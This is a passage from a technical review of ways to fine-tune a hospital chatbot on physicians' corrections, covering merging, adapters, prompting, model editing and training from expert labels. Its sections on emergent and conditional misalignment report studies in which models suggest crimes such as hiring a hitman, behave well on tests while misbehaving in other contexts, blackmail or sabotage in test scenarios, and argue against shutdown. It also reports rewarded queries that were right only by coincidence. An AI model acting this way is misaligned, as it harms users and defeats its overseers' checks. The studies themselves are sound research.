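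Adding the ordinary model's change alone gave Llama-3.2-3B a harmlessness score of 1.97, and also subtracting the reversed model's change raised it to 3.59. Part of that gain may come from making a larger overall change. If the two changes are the same length, a cosine of −0.61 between them makes their difference about 1.8 times as long as either one.

### Routers and switchable adapters

With a router, separately trained parts don't have to be blended into one set of parameters. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) added separately trained parts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety to a seven-billion-parameter chat model. In each layer, their system, BAR, keeps a frozen copy of the original model's feed-forward network, which holds a large part of the layer's parameters, and adds one new network per domain. A small router sets how much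 weight each network gets for each token.

| System | Overall | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.3 | 48.9 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 51.3 |
| Merging | 36.9 | 42.6 | 32.9 | 25.1 | 78.5 |
| Retraining on all domains together | 47.8 | 43.9 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 92.8 |
| BAR | 49.1 | 38.7 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 94.0 |

BAR performed far better than merging. When the specialists also received extra pre-training on domain text, the merged model scored only 6.5 overall, which is close to useless. Such training doesn't always make merging fail, since the medical model in MergeAlign had also been trained on domain text. Morrison and colleagues think their specialists had become too different from one another.

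The chat result is more worrying for the hospital. BAR lost 10 points even though it keeps a frozen copy of the original network, while retraining everything together lost only 5. The single-domain models had already fallen to between 38 and 43 before they were combined, so combining them was not the main cause. The frozen copy gives only partial protection because the new networks also contribute to the answers, and training changed some of the layers that all the networks share. Scores for knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

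Keeping the networks separate made updates easier. Replacing the code network with a better one raised the code score from 33.4 to 49.9, and no other category fell by more than half a point.

A gated adapter is simpler, since it is either on or off for a whole request. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, built one called PRISM, which works as follows:

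1. The model writes questions suited to each of 12 roles, such as a mathematician or a safety monitor.
2. It answers each question with and without a description of the role in its prompt.
3. The same model judges the two answers in both orders. The role's answer wins only if the model picks it both times.
4. A low-rank adapter learns to reproduce the winning answers without the description.
5. A small gate learns to predict from the question whether the role would help, and turns the adapter on only if it would.

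The gate takes as input the output of the model's first layer, which the adapter doesn't change. When the gate is closed, the original model produces the answer. Hu and colleagues compared the gated adapter with keeping the adapter always on and with putting the matching role's description in the prompt.

| Model and method | Open-ended tasks (out of 10) | Knowledge (MMLU) | Harmful requests refused |
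|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 7.56 | 71.7 | 60.3 |
| Role in the prompt | 7.53 | 69.0 | 67.3 |
| Adapter always on | 7.53 | 67.4 | 59.6 |
| Gated adapter | 7.76 | 71.7 | 63.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 7.23 | 68.4 | 52.9 |
| Role in the prompt | 7.46 | 46.3 | 62.0 |
| Adapter always on | 7.25 | 68.4 | 51.4 |
| Gated adapter | 7.76 | 68.4 | 52.9 |

The gate preserved knowledge scores in both models, but only Qwen needed it, since Llama lost nothing on that test with the adapter always on. The gains on open-ended tasks were small, and a language model judged them. The roles also reflected the model's own idea of an expert, so PRISM tests the gate rather than real physicians' preferences. With two models trained to reason at length, the gate sent more than 97 percent of requests to the original model and changed little.

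### Putting the expert's instructions in the prompt

A prompt changes no parameters, but it can still make answers worse. Llama's knowledge score fell by 22 points when the prompt included a role, a bigger loss than the adapter caused in either model. In social science it scored 21.8 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. A prompt can't erase knowledge, so the role description must have interfered with how the model used what it knew or chose between the options.

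Hu and colleagues found that role descriptions tended to improve tone, format and refusals but hurt factual recall and coding. Longer descriptions strengthened both effects. On one test, which used prompts meant to trick Qwen into giving harmful answers, a long safety description raised the refusal rate from 53.2 to 70.9 percent, about twice the gain from a very short one. Qwen's knowledge score was 71.6 percent with no description, 68.0 with a very short one and 66.3 with a long one.

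These described a character, whereas the hospital wants specific behavior. Prompting is probably enough for a preference like "Ask the child's age before giving advice", which is short and requires no medical knowledge that the chatbot lacks. Information in the prompt can also help with harder tasks, as the worked examples did in the self-distillation experiments. In *PANDA* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), insights drawn from the preferences of specialist models improved a general model at classification and interactive tasks without fine-tuning. This would be useful if the hospital licenses a closed model whose parameters it can't change.

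Prompting is less reliable when an instruction goes against a strong habit. Shahriar and colleagues told Mistral-7B not to answer medical questions. The expert answer was still the most probable for 60 percent of questions, and GPT-4 classed only 30 percent of Mistral's written replies as refusals. Mistral-7B is a small model from 2023, and current models follow instructions much better. The hospital should therefore repeat the test on its own chatbot before concluding that it needs training. Bridgewater, the investment firm, made this kind of comparison using its own experts' judgements.

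Putting instructions in the prompt also makes each answer more expensive. Shahriar and colleagues estimate that their instructions, which were nearly as long as the questions, doubled the cost of each answer. A page of guidance about fever would add to the cost of every patient message, while a trained adapter would not need that page in the prompt.

### Routing errors, upkeep and mixed requests

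A gate can turn an adapter on when it isn't needed or leave it off when it is. In Qwen, PRISM's gate turned the adapter on for about 6 percent of general-knowledge questions and for 73 to 78 percent of harmful requests. Suppose the hospital's gate had similar rates and received 900 requests for letters and code and 100 messages about fever in a day. It would use the physicians' adapter on about 54 of the letter and code requests and leave it off for about 25 of the fever messages.

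The hospital can avoid most of these errors because it usually knows where a request comes from. It could turn on the adapter, or add the physicians' instructions, in the service for patients but not in the tool for staff. BAR can't be switched as simply, because it normally uses all five of its networks at once. With only three active, its mathematics score fell from 56.2 to 19.5. Running all five takes more computation, and the model grows with each domain.

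Upkeep is harder when the underlying model changes. Morrison and colleagues would have to retrain every domain's network to upgrade the original model. A difference vector fits only models with the same architecture, though it may still work after a smaller update. Shahriar and colleagues added their medical vector to a version of Mistral that had since received safety training. Moving λ from −1 to 1 raised the share of expert answers by 81 points, while safety accuracy varied by only 11 points. PRISM's gate rules out standard merging, so a second team could not simply add its own adapter. Written instructions are the easiest to move to a new model, but their effects differed so much between Qwen and Llama that the hospital would need to test them again.

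Some requests belong to two domains. A nurse might ask the staff tool for a referral letter about an eight-week-old with a fever. The letter should follow the hospital's usual format and meet the physicians' standard for what to record about a feverish baby. PRISM's gate makes one decision for the whole request, so it would have to apply the adapter to all of the letter or none. BAR can change the mixture from token to token, which suits such a request better, but its benchmarks tested each domain separately. For this letter, the simplest solution may be to put the physicians' checklist in the staff tool's prompt whenever the patient is a young child.

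## Tests of how far a correction spreads

Training physicians' corrections into the hospital's chatbot can change its replies to messages that no physician reviewed. The hospital wants some of these changes. If the chatbot learns from 2,000 messages about fever to ask the child's age, it should also ask when a parent writes that a baby is "burning up", even if none of those messages contains that phrase. Ideally, it would also ask before answering a question about how much medicine to give. But the hospital does not want the training to change how the chatbot handles dangerous requests.

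Developers check whether a correction carries over to unseen cases in the same domain by scoring the model on held-out messages about fever. They test transfer to a related task with messages that call for the same skill, such as questions about doses, and keep all messages of that kind out of training. Unintended changes in conduct are harder to find because developers have to guess where to look. They ask the model questions unrelated to the training, both before and after it. They also train a control model on the same prompts with different answers, to see whether a change came from the content of the answers or from fine-tuning in general.

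### Unseen cases and related tasks

Learning may not carry over even to very similar questions. When Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on answers to HealthBench questions, its scores rose on those questions but not on held-out ones. Their rubric training, by contrast, improved answers to new medical questions and to general requests. Held-out data usually comes from the same source as the training data. If the hospital collected all its fever messages in one winter, the held-out messages would involve the same illnesses as the training messages, and a model that scored well on them might still do worse on messages sent in summer.

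In an early test on a related task in 2020, OpenAI trained models on people's preferences about summaries of Reddit posts and then tried them on news articles. *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes a procedure much like the one later used for InstructGPT. About 80 contractors compared pairs of summaries, and they preferred those from a 6.7-billion-parameter model to the posters' own 70 percent of the time. The contractors tended to favour longer summaries, and the model had learned to write up to the length limit. Controlling for length reduced the figure to 65 percent.

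The news articles were more than twice as long as the Reddit posts and very different in style. The model had read news during pre-training, but all the human preferences were about summaries of Reddit posts. The contractors still rated its news summaries above the human-written ones in the dataset, after controlling for length. OpenAI concluded that the model had learned something general about summarising. That is plausible, though the company acknowledged that the human summaries weren't of the highest possible quality. The same group of contractors judged both tasks, and their preferences carried over from posts to articles, but a newspaper's editors might have preferred other summaries.

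De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) found much less transfer in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on worked mathematics answers that always put the final answer in a box. They wanted the model to box its answers on every subject, but when they asked it for gift advice, facts or technical instructions, it used a box only 10.3 percent of the time.

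The Reddit and news tasks both asked for a summary, while a mathematics problem and a request for gift ideas have little in common. The mathematics examples also gave no sign that the rule applied more widely. The hospital's questions about fever and about doses fall somewhere between these cases in similarity. Including some dose questions in training would be safer than relying on the habit to carry over.

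### When training on wrong answers spreads

Emergent misalignment is a kind of unintended spread in which training on a narrow set of bad answers can make a model behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the original experiment, which they first published in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning about the flaw. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave harmful answers to 20 percent of a small set of unrelated questions, compared with 0 percent before training. When a user complained about her husband, for example, it suggested hiring a hitman. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of harmful answers was about 50 percent.

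Betley and colleagues chose questions that left room for harmful answers, so these rates don't apply to everyday use. In the control conditions, models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Models trained to comply with harmful requests complied with them but did not show the same broad change. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the answers matters more than the code itself.

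Training on bad advice can have the same effect. Betley and colleagues summarise work by other researchers who fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations. The medical data included advice that a parent give vinegar to a child who might have swallowed bleach. The fine-tuned models gave harmful answers to unrelated questions up to 40 percent of the time. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a similar result for Llama-3.3-70B, whose rate of such answers rose from 0 to 40.7 percent after training on risky financial advice.

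Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI ran a broader set of controls in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any advice field made it broadly misaligned, while correct answers did not. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused misalignment, so the problem isn't limited to training by imitation.

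The researchers then mixed correct and subtly wrong health answers in the training data. Some misalignment appeared when 25 percent of the answers were wrong, whereas insecure code had to make up 75 percent of the data. A hospital's physicians are unlikely to write that many wrong replies. But the share of wrong answers could easily exceed 25 percent if the hospital fine-tuned its chatbot on the winners of comparisons between two bad answers, and many of the electrocardiogram comparisons in MOOVE were probably of this kind.

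Honest mistakes may be less harmful than these experiments suggest, because GPT-4o wrote the wrong answers on request. When Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained models on human-written data, they found broad misalignment only where the trained model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

### Measuring the unintended change

Many of these studies use fewer than ten test questions and a single score from a judging model, so a confused model may look malicious. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a more careful test called EMERGE. It has 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and dangerous content, each with its own scoring rubric. For each trained model, the researchers leave out test items from the domain it was trained on, so a model trained on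 bad medical advice does not lose marks for giving more of it. They score coherence separately and count an answer as misaligned only if it makes sense.

The test covered eight open models and 13 training datasets. Twelve of the datasets also had control models, trained on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls' overall shift towards misalignment was close to zero. Models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate could differ a lot in which behaviours had changed. A hospital that watched only a general misalignment score could miss a rise in false medical claims if some other behaviour improved.

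Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so some differences between models could be due to chance. The controls are still strong evidence that the wrong answers caused the change, because the control models had the same prompts, settings and random seed.

### Why it spreads

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which people can interpret. One feature, which they call a "toxic persona", became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced harmful answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed them. On this account, training on wrong advice strengthens a pattern that the model already learned from pre-training text and that affects its answers on every subject.

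A related explanation is that the broad change is easier to learn than the narrow one. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises an argument that a general tendency towards bad answers is more stable than one confined to a single subject, and fits the training data with lower loss.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the change is less general than it looks. For 822 prompts from Chatbot Arena, they measured how far the original model's internal representation of each prompt lay from the average representation of the training prompts. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the trained model's answer tended to be. The correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, although this figure uses the layer of each model that gave the best result. Because the distances come from the original model,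 a developer could estimate before training where harm is most likely.

The format of the training data also mattered. Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote the same content as advice or code, and the code version produced 52.5 percent less misalignment on average. Betley and colleagues had similarly found that their models misbehaved more often when a question had the same format as the training data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a test prompt before training could help predict how it would answer afterwards.

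This gives the theory that training spreads through shared parameters some practical use. Shared vocabulary was a poor predictor of which preference pairs would cause forgetting, but distance between internal representations may be a better one. If the hospital's data contained wrong advice about fever, the hospital should expect the most damage in the model's other replies to patients and probably less in the code it writes.

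Li, Dai and colleagues regard their results as evidence against the persona account. Prompting a model to play an evil character did not produce the same relationship with distance. They also took a direction from the internal activity of a model trained on insecure code and used it to try to remove misalignment from a model trained on bad medical advice, but this made the misalignment worse. That is good evidence against a single direction shared by all misaligned models. It doesn't rule out a persona feature that becomes active mainly on prompts similar to the training data, which would fit both sets of results.

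### Remedies and their limits

The easiest remedy may be to train less. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. Models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping early prevented misalignment in most cases and kept more than 90 percent of task performance. Where developers couldn't stop early, a lower learning rate removed 76.5 percent of the misalignment.

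Betley and colleagues are more pessimistic about early stopping, because their 32-billion-parameter Qwen model kept improving on the coding task after misalignment had begun to appear. The two findings are compatible if the developer is willing to give up the last part of the improvement. Zhang and colleagues tried several learning schedules on one task and found no strong run that was better aligned while fitting the training data equally well, so gentle training may work partly because the model learns less.

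A KL penalty can also help if it covers the right prompts. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues that used such a penalty to find a change that stayed narrow. Changing a model's internal activity while it runs has only partly worked. In the misaligned Llama-3.3-70B, steering towards honesty lowered the rate of harmful answers from 40.7 percent to between 21 and 24 percent.

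Retraining a misaligned model on good answers can quickly reduce misalignment, but some of the improvement may come from the length of the answers. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 small steps, which reduced misalignment to 0.1 percent. Training on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 percent. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a similarly fast recovery in its own experiments came largely from a difference in answer length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, repeated training could make the models misaligned and aligned again.

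A model can also pass the usual tests and still misbehave in contexts that resemble its bad training data. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined three remedies: diluting bad data with good data, retraining on good conversations afterwards, and inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour and omits it when the model is in use. All three could lower misalignment on general questions while leaving it intact in contexts similar to the bad data.

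This also complicates the control in which users asked for insecure code. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on those requests still wrote insecure code about as often as the misaligned models. They also gave some harmful answers to unrelated questions when the prompt mentioned teaching a cybersecurity class. Including the requests in training had partly tied the behaviour to a context.

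The hospital should therefore remove wrong answers before training, and make its safety questions look like messages from its patients. A general safety benchmark might not reproduce the conditions in which the problem appears.

### Whether harmless training weakens refusals

Emergent misalignment and a weaker tendency to refuse dangerous requests can each occur without the other, so the hospital needs to test for both. Betley and colleagues found that their emergently misaligned models, which were trained on insecure code, usually still refused explicit harmful requests.

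Research in 2023 showed that fine-tuning on ordinary instructions can weaken a model's refusals, and Fraser and colleagues confirmed this in 2025. That year, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues also found that GPT-4o became mildly incoherent and misaligned after 5 to 10 steps of fine-tuning on harmless data written by people. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on replies written by its physicians could have the same problem, because the model's other habits may depend partly on its usual style.

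Measurements from 2026 suggest that the damage can be small. The always-on adapter in Hu and colleagues' experiment lowered refusals of harmful requests by less than two points, probably because it had learned from answers the models wrote themselves. Results for the control models in EMERGE also suggest little damage. A refusal counts as a good answer for half of the behaviours in the test, including dangerous content and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so if training on good answers had badly weakened refusals, the effect would probably have shown up in the controls' overall result.

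However, Domingues and colleagues trained only lightly, with low-rank adapters and a single pass through the data, and their control answers were deliberately well-behaved. A set of physicians' replies might contain no refusals, and many would answer questions about overdoses or poisons in detail because a patient needs to know. The chatbot could learn from these replies to answer similar questions from people who intend harm. The hospital can test for this with pairs of messages that ask for nearly the same information, one from a worried parent and one from someone who wants to hurt another person.

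### Rewriting a single fact

Suppose the maximum daily dose of a medicine falls from 4 grams to 3. The hospital could try to change that one fact in the chatbot's parameters, without training on a set of examples. The best-known method is ROME (rank-one model editing), from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). It treats one matrix, W, in a middle layer as a store of facts. When the model processes the medicine's name, it computes a list of numbers called a key, k. Multiplying W by k gives another list, W × k, which helps later layers produce the dose.

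ROME first searches for a new list, v, that makes the model answer "3 grams". It then changes the matrix to

new W = W + (v − W × k) × uᵀ / (uᵀ × k)

Here u is a version of k, adjusted to reduce the effect on keys that are common in ordinary text. Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly v, so the layer now produces the output the edit was meant to give. But any other key, q, also changes the output, by

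(v − W × k) × (uᵀ × q) / (uᵀ × k)

If the ratio at the end is 0.02, the output for q moves by 2 percent of the full edit. One such shift is usually harmless. After 1,000 edits of equal size in random directions, the shifts would typically add up to 0.02 × √1,000, or about 63 percent of a full edit. If the shifts were all in the same direction, they would add up to 20 times a full edit.

The formula also has no term for the consequences of an edit. If the old limit allowed 1 gram four times a day and the new one does not, the edited chatbot could state the new maximum correctly and still recommend the old schedule, because the schedule may depend on other keys or layers. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) tested this kind of consequence and found that editing methods often failed to make related facts consistent with the edit. Putting the new fact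 in the prompt worked best.

Training on documents can do better at this, as self-distillation did with indirect questions about the disasters of 2025. But that model learned from whole articles, while an edit usually starts with one sentence.

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that direct edits worked less than 40 percent of the time under realistic conditions, compared with more than 95 percent in earlier reports. Many earlier tests had given the model the preceding words of the correct answer as it wrote, which made the task much easier. When the researchers made edits one after another, the methods failed badly by 1,000 edits.

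General ability can decline as well. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that a model edited repeatedly with ROME or a related method slowly loses earlier edits and some of its skill at other tasks, and then its performance collapses. Newer methods such as AlphaEdit try to prevent this by choosing changes that leave a sample of other knowledge untouched. For one changed dose, the hospital would be safer adding a line to the prompt, which it can correct or remove the next time the guidance changes.

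### Reasons or examples

A physician's reply can include the reason for a rule along with an example of it. The reply might explain that a child's age matters because fever in a very young baby can signal a serious infection. If the chatbot learned the reason, it might apply the rule to cases the examples don't cover.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea at Anthropic. Earlier Claude models had sometimes behaved badly in fictional scenarios where an AI agent could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. The researchers trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured their average rate of misconduct across these three scenarios.

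| Training data | Size, in tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of good behaviour in almost the same situation had little effect. Answers that also explained the choice worked much better. In the conversations used for the last row, a user faced the dilemma and Claude only gave advice, yet training on them changed what Claude did when it was acting for itself with software tools. The model trained on this small dataset also had the best overall score on a separate, broader assessment of misbehaviour.

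The datasets differed in more than the reasons they gave. To get answers with more reasoning, the team gave the model extra instructions, which could have improved the answers in other ways. For the advice conversations, Claude also rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, the company's written principles for Claude. Without that step, misconduct was 19 percent. The experiment shows that the effects of training on carefully written answers spread much further than those of training on merely acceptable ones, and that explanations probably account for much of the difference.

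In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the company's public description of intended model behaviour around five values. It also said that OpenAI was exploring the same approach, training that would teach models why the principles matter. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, the company admits that its models don't yet fully reflect the document.

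De la Fuente and Conmy tested a much simpler version with their boxed answers. To each training answer, they added one sentence in which the model stated that it always puts its final answer in a box, without giving a reason. The share of boxed answers outside mathematics rose from 10.3 to 94.5 percent. A neutral sentence, which only mentioned that the question came from a larger set, raised the share to 62.5 percent, and the researchers can't explain why. Some of the increase therefore did not come from understanding the rule.

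Their experiment on animal welfare is closer to what the hospital wants. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on advice about food, pets and pest control. Training on answers that explained why animal suffering mattered led the model to show more concern for animals on new prompts than training on answers that gave the same advice for ordinary practical reasons. The model still answered coding questions normally. Including reasons can apparently spread a behavior to new cases without spreading it to unrelated tasks, which matters if the chatbot should ask about age in new medical cases but not in the middle of a programming task.

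Explanations can spread bad behaviour too. In another test, training the model on answers that explained why its continued operation was worth preserving made it argue more strongly against being shut down. A physician's mistaken reason could therefore affect more replies than a single mistaken answer would.

Qwen3.5-4B learned the behaviour more strongly from explanations written by GPT-4.1, but it did worse on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. When Qwen rewrote the explanations itself, it kept more of its GPQA score but learned the behaviour less well. The hospital would face the same choice between its physicians' own wording and a version rewritten by the chatbot.

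Replay reduced this trade-off in a larger model. De la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3-32B on answers written by Claude, mixed with ordinary requests that Qwen had answered itself. This restored most of the lost GPQA score and kept the new behaviour. Adding Qwen's answers only after the main training also restored the score but weakened the behaviour. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues had found almost no loss of what was trained when they used re-invocation after fine-tuning, perhaps because they measured task accuracy rather than a behavioural habit. Later harmless fine-tuning could erase the behaviour while leaving general ability intact, so the hospital would have to repeat its fever tests after any further training, even training meant only to improve the referral letters.

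## Company reports: models trained on in-house expert judgement

Some companies have trained models on judgements that only their own specialists can make, as the hospital wants to do with its physicians. The companies' reports describe practical work with real experts, but each company chose its own tasks, its own tests and what to publish.

### Sorting documents as investors would

Bridgewater worked with Thinking Machines Lab and used its training service. *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes six tasks from investors' daily work. Three are to judge whether a news article is relevant to a senior investor, whether a central bank document signals where interest rates are heading, and whether a research document helps answer an investor's question. The other three involve separating useful content from boilerplate in research documents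 and emails.

Investors find these tasks easy but struggle to explain their decisions. In one example, an article about Donald Trump's claim to Greenland was irrelevant to US markets, while one about his threat of new tariffs on China was relevant.

The table shows average accuracy for general models with a prompt that only stated the task and with instructions written by Bridgewater's experts.

| Model | Plain prompt | Experts' instructions |
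|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.2 | 77.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.2 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.5 | 78.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.6 | 78.0 |

The experts also redefined some tasks. For example, they split "relevant" into "interesting" and "uninteresting", because some financially relevant news, such as a small company's stock market listing, wouldn't interest a Bridgewater investor who follows whole economies. Automatic methods for improving the prompts brought no further improvement. No general model reached the 80 percent accuracy investors wanted before they would rely on a system.

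A fine-tuned version of Qwen3-235B, an open model, reached 84.7 percent accuracy. It made 29.8 percent fewer errors than the best general model (an error rate of 15.3 percent versus 21.8 percent), at a cost per task 13.8 times lower.

Written instructions raised GPT-5.5's score by 29.7 points, so the experts could put much of their judgement into words. The trained model scored a further 6.5 points higher, which is good evidence that a model can also learn some of the judgement they couldn't put into words. But part of that gain may come from learning where Bridgewater likes to cut boilerplate, which has little to do with financial judgement. Labelled examples in the prompt might also have narrowed the gap, but Su and colleagues don't report giving the general models any.

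Su and colleagues also don't report how often two investors agreed with each other. If that figure were only 85 percent, the trained model would agree with an investor about as often as another investor does. The comparison also includes no models newer than May 2026. Su and colleagues argue that general models are improving slowly on these tasks, but GPT-5.5 scored 2.4 points higher than GPT-5.4, which came out only seven weeks earlier.

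### Sending only contested labels to experts

Bridgewater first bought labels from non-experts, and models trained on them performed poorly because many labels were wrong. Having investors check every document would have been expensive, so the team used a cheaper procedure:

1. Train a model on the non-experts' labels.
2. Have that model label the same documents again.
3. Send investors only the documents where the model's label differs from the non-expert's.
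4. Correct the training data and train a new model on it.

This works because a model learns regular patterns more easily than isolated mistakes. If it can't reproduce a label it was trained on, the label may be wrong or the document may be difficult, so it's worth having an expert review it. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 labels are wrong, and the model's output differs from 1,500 of those and from 500 correct ones. The investors would review 2,000 documents instead of 10,000, and correcting the 1,500 errors would cut the error rate from 20 to 5 percent.

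The procedure can't find mistakes that the non-experts make consistently, because the model learns those too. If clerical staff at the hospital always marked a message about a drowsy baby as routine, the model would agree with them and no physician would see it. The first model must also stop training before it memorises every label. The hospital could guard against both problems by also sending physicians a random sample of the uncontested messages.

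Label errors do more damage than some earlier research suggested. That research found that reinforcement learning on exclusively wrong answers lowered a model's performance by only about 5 percent. Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR* (2026) found that 16 percent of the supposedly wrong answers were right. With those removed, a small mathematics model trained on wrong answers was 9 percent less accurate than one trained on correct answers. When half the answers were wrong, models trained with each of five improved algorithms still lost more than 5 percent on at least one test.

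### What each part of the training added

Bridgewater AIA Labs started with standard GRPO, which greatly improved Qwen's accuracy but left it below 80 percent. Its report describes three changes that raised accuracy further.

**Alternating tasks.** Each batch of training examples came from one task, and the batches rotated through all six, so the model never went long without training on any of them. This improved accuracy by 12.1 percent over mixing tasks within each batch.

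The answers in a batch come from a slightly older version of the model, so training multiplies each token's update by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the older version wrote it. If a token's probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.05, the ratio is 5, and that one token can distort the whole update. A modified loss called CISPO limits the ratio, with different limits for increases and decreases. It improved accuracy by 10.1 percent.

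**A moving teacher.** The third change penalised the model for drifting from a teacher, which was an earlier version of itself. In outline, the training signal for each token was

score for the task − weight × ln(model's probability / teacher's probability)

Every 20 steps, the team checked accuracy on held-out examples. If accuracy had reached a new high, the current model became the teacher. This improved accuracy by 3.1 percent over keeping the original Qwen as the teacher.

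The team measured these effects by removing one part of the finished recipe at a time, so the effects can't be added together. Leaving out either of the first two changes would have lowered accuracy below 78.2 percent, and Bridgewater would have done better to give GPT-5.5 its experts' instructions instead.

### What a moving teacher protects

A penalty for drifting from the original model limits the total change on the training prompts. A moving teacher limits only the change since the last promotion. If training reached the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty before each promotion, then after k rounds the result would be

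best(y) = ref(y) × exp(k × r(y)/β) / Z

That is the optimum for a single round with a penalty weight of β/k, so each promotion in effect weakens the penalty for moving away from the original model. In the fever example, with β at 1 and one point of reward for asking the child's age, the probability of asking would rise from 10 percent to 23 percent in the first round, 45 percent in the second and 69 percent in the third. Twenty steps are probably too few to reach the optimum, so the model would move away more slowly than this.

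This helps a model learn something its original version rarely did, but it does little to protect the model's old abilities. Bridgewater chose a new teacher based only on its performance on the trained tasks. If the hospital did the same, a chatbot that had become better at fever messages but worse at letters would become the teacher, and the penalty would then keep later versions close to it. On-policy training might still limit the loss, but Bridgewater didn't measure it.

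A model can recover old abilities through distillation only if its teacher still has them. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on the company's internal documents, then used the original Qwen3-8B as a fixed teacher on general chat prompts.

| Model | Questions about the company | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
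| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then taught by the original | 41% | 83% |

This is the re-invocation method that Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues later tested. The hospital could use a moving teacher on fever messages and the original chatbot as the teacher on letters and code.

### Database queries

Bridgewater's August 2026 report, *Putting Task Expertise into RL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), describes training Kimi-K2.6, an open model, with reinforcement learning to turn questions such as "Which products sold best?" into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The model's answers can be checked by running the query, unlike the investors' judgements.

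Experts checked 2,500 training examples from the public dataset BIRD and found at least one error in 61 percent of them. The same team's technical paper, *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026), reports that 90.6 percent of the errors an AI reviewer flagged were real, but that it found only 24.5 percent of all errors. Bridgewater's method for contested labels works differently and may find more, but the AI reviewer's low detection rate is a reason to check how many errors Bridgewater's method misses.

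Training on the corrected examples raised the model's accuracy by 7.2 points, while training on the original dataset, which was 3.8 times larger, lowered it by 7.0 points.

Experts also found that about a third of the rewarded queries were not equivalent to the correct one and had produced the right result by coincidence. One query averaged the prices of individual items instead of whole orders, which gave the right result only because every order in the test database contained a single item. The team added a program that checks whether a query is equivalent to the correct one, and reduced the reward when it wasn't.

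The model also sometimes ignored information in the prompt. For example, the prompt defined "sodium-free" as zero sodium, but the model used a limit of 5, presumably from its earlier training. The team made the model list each supplied requirement and check its query against the list, and penalized it for skipping either step. In small samples, the share of failures caused by ignored information fell from 8 of 33 to 1 of 23. A chatbot could similarly ignore a new dose in its prompt, so the hospital's physicians could add a similar check.

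The two reward changes added 2.8 points, bringing accuracy to 91.37 percent. When the model wrote 16 queries and chose among them by majority vote, it reached 92.97 percent, about the same as the human score of 92.96 percent, although people answered a different set of BIRD questions. It was also more accurate than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, at 12 to 15 percent of their cost.

Corrected data also helped on two harder SQL tests, one in a different dialect. That is evidence of transfer to related tasks, but the team tested nothing outside SQL.

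### A legal model with general tests

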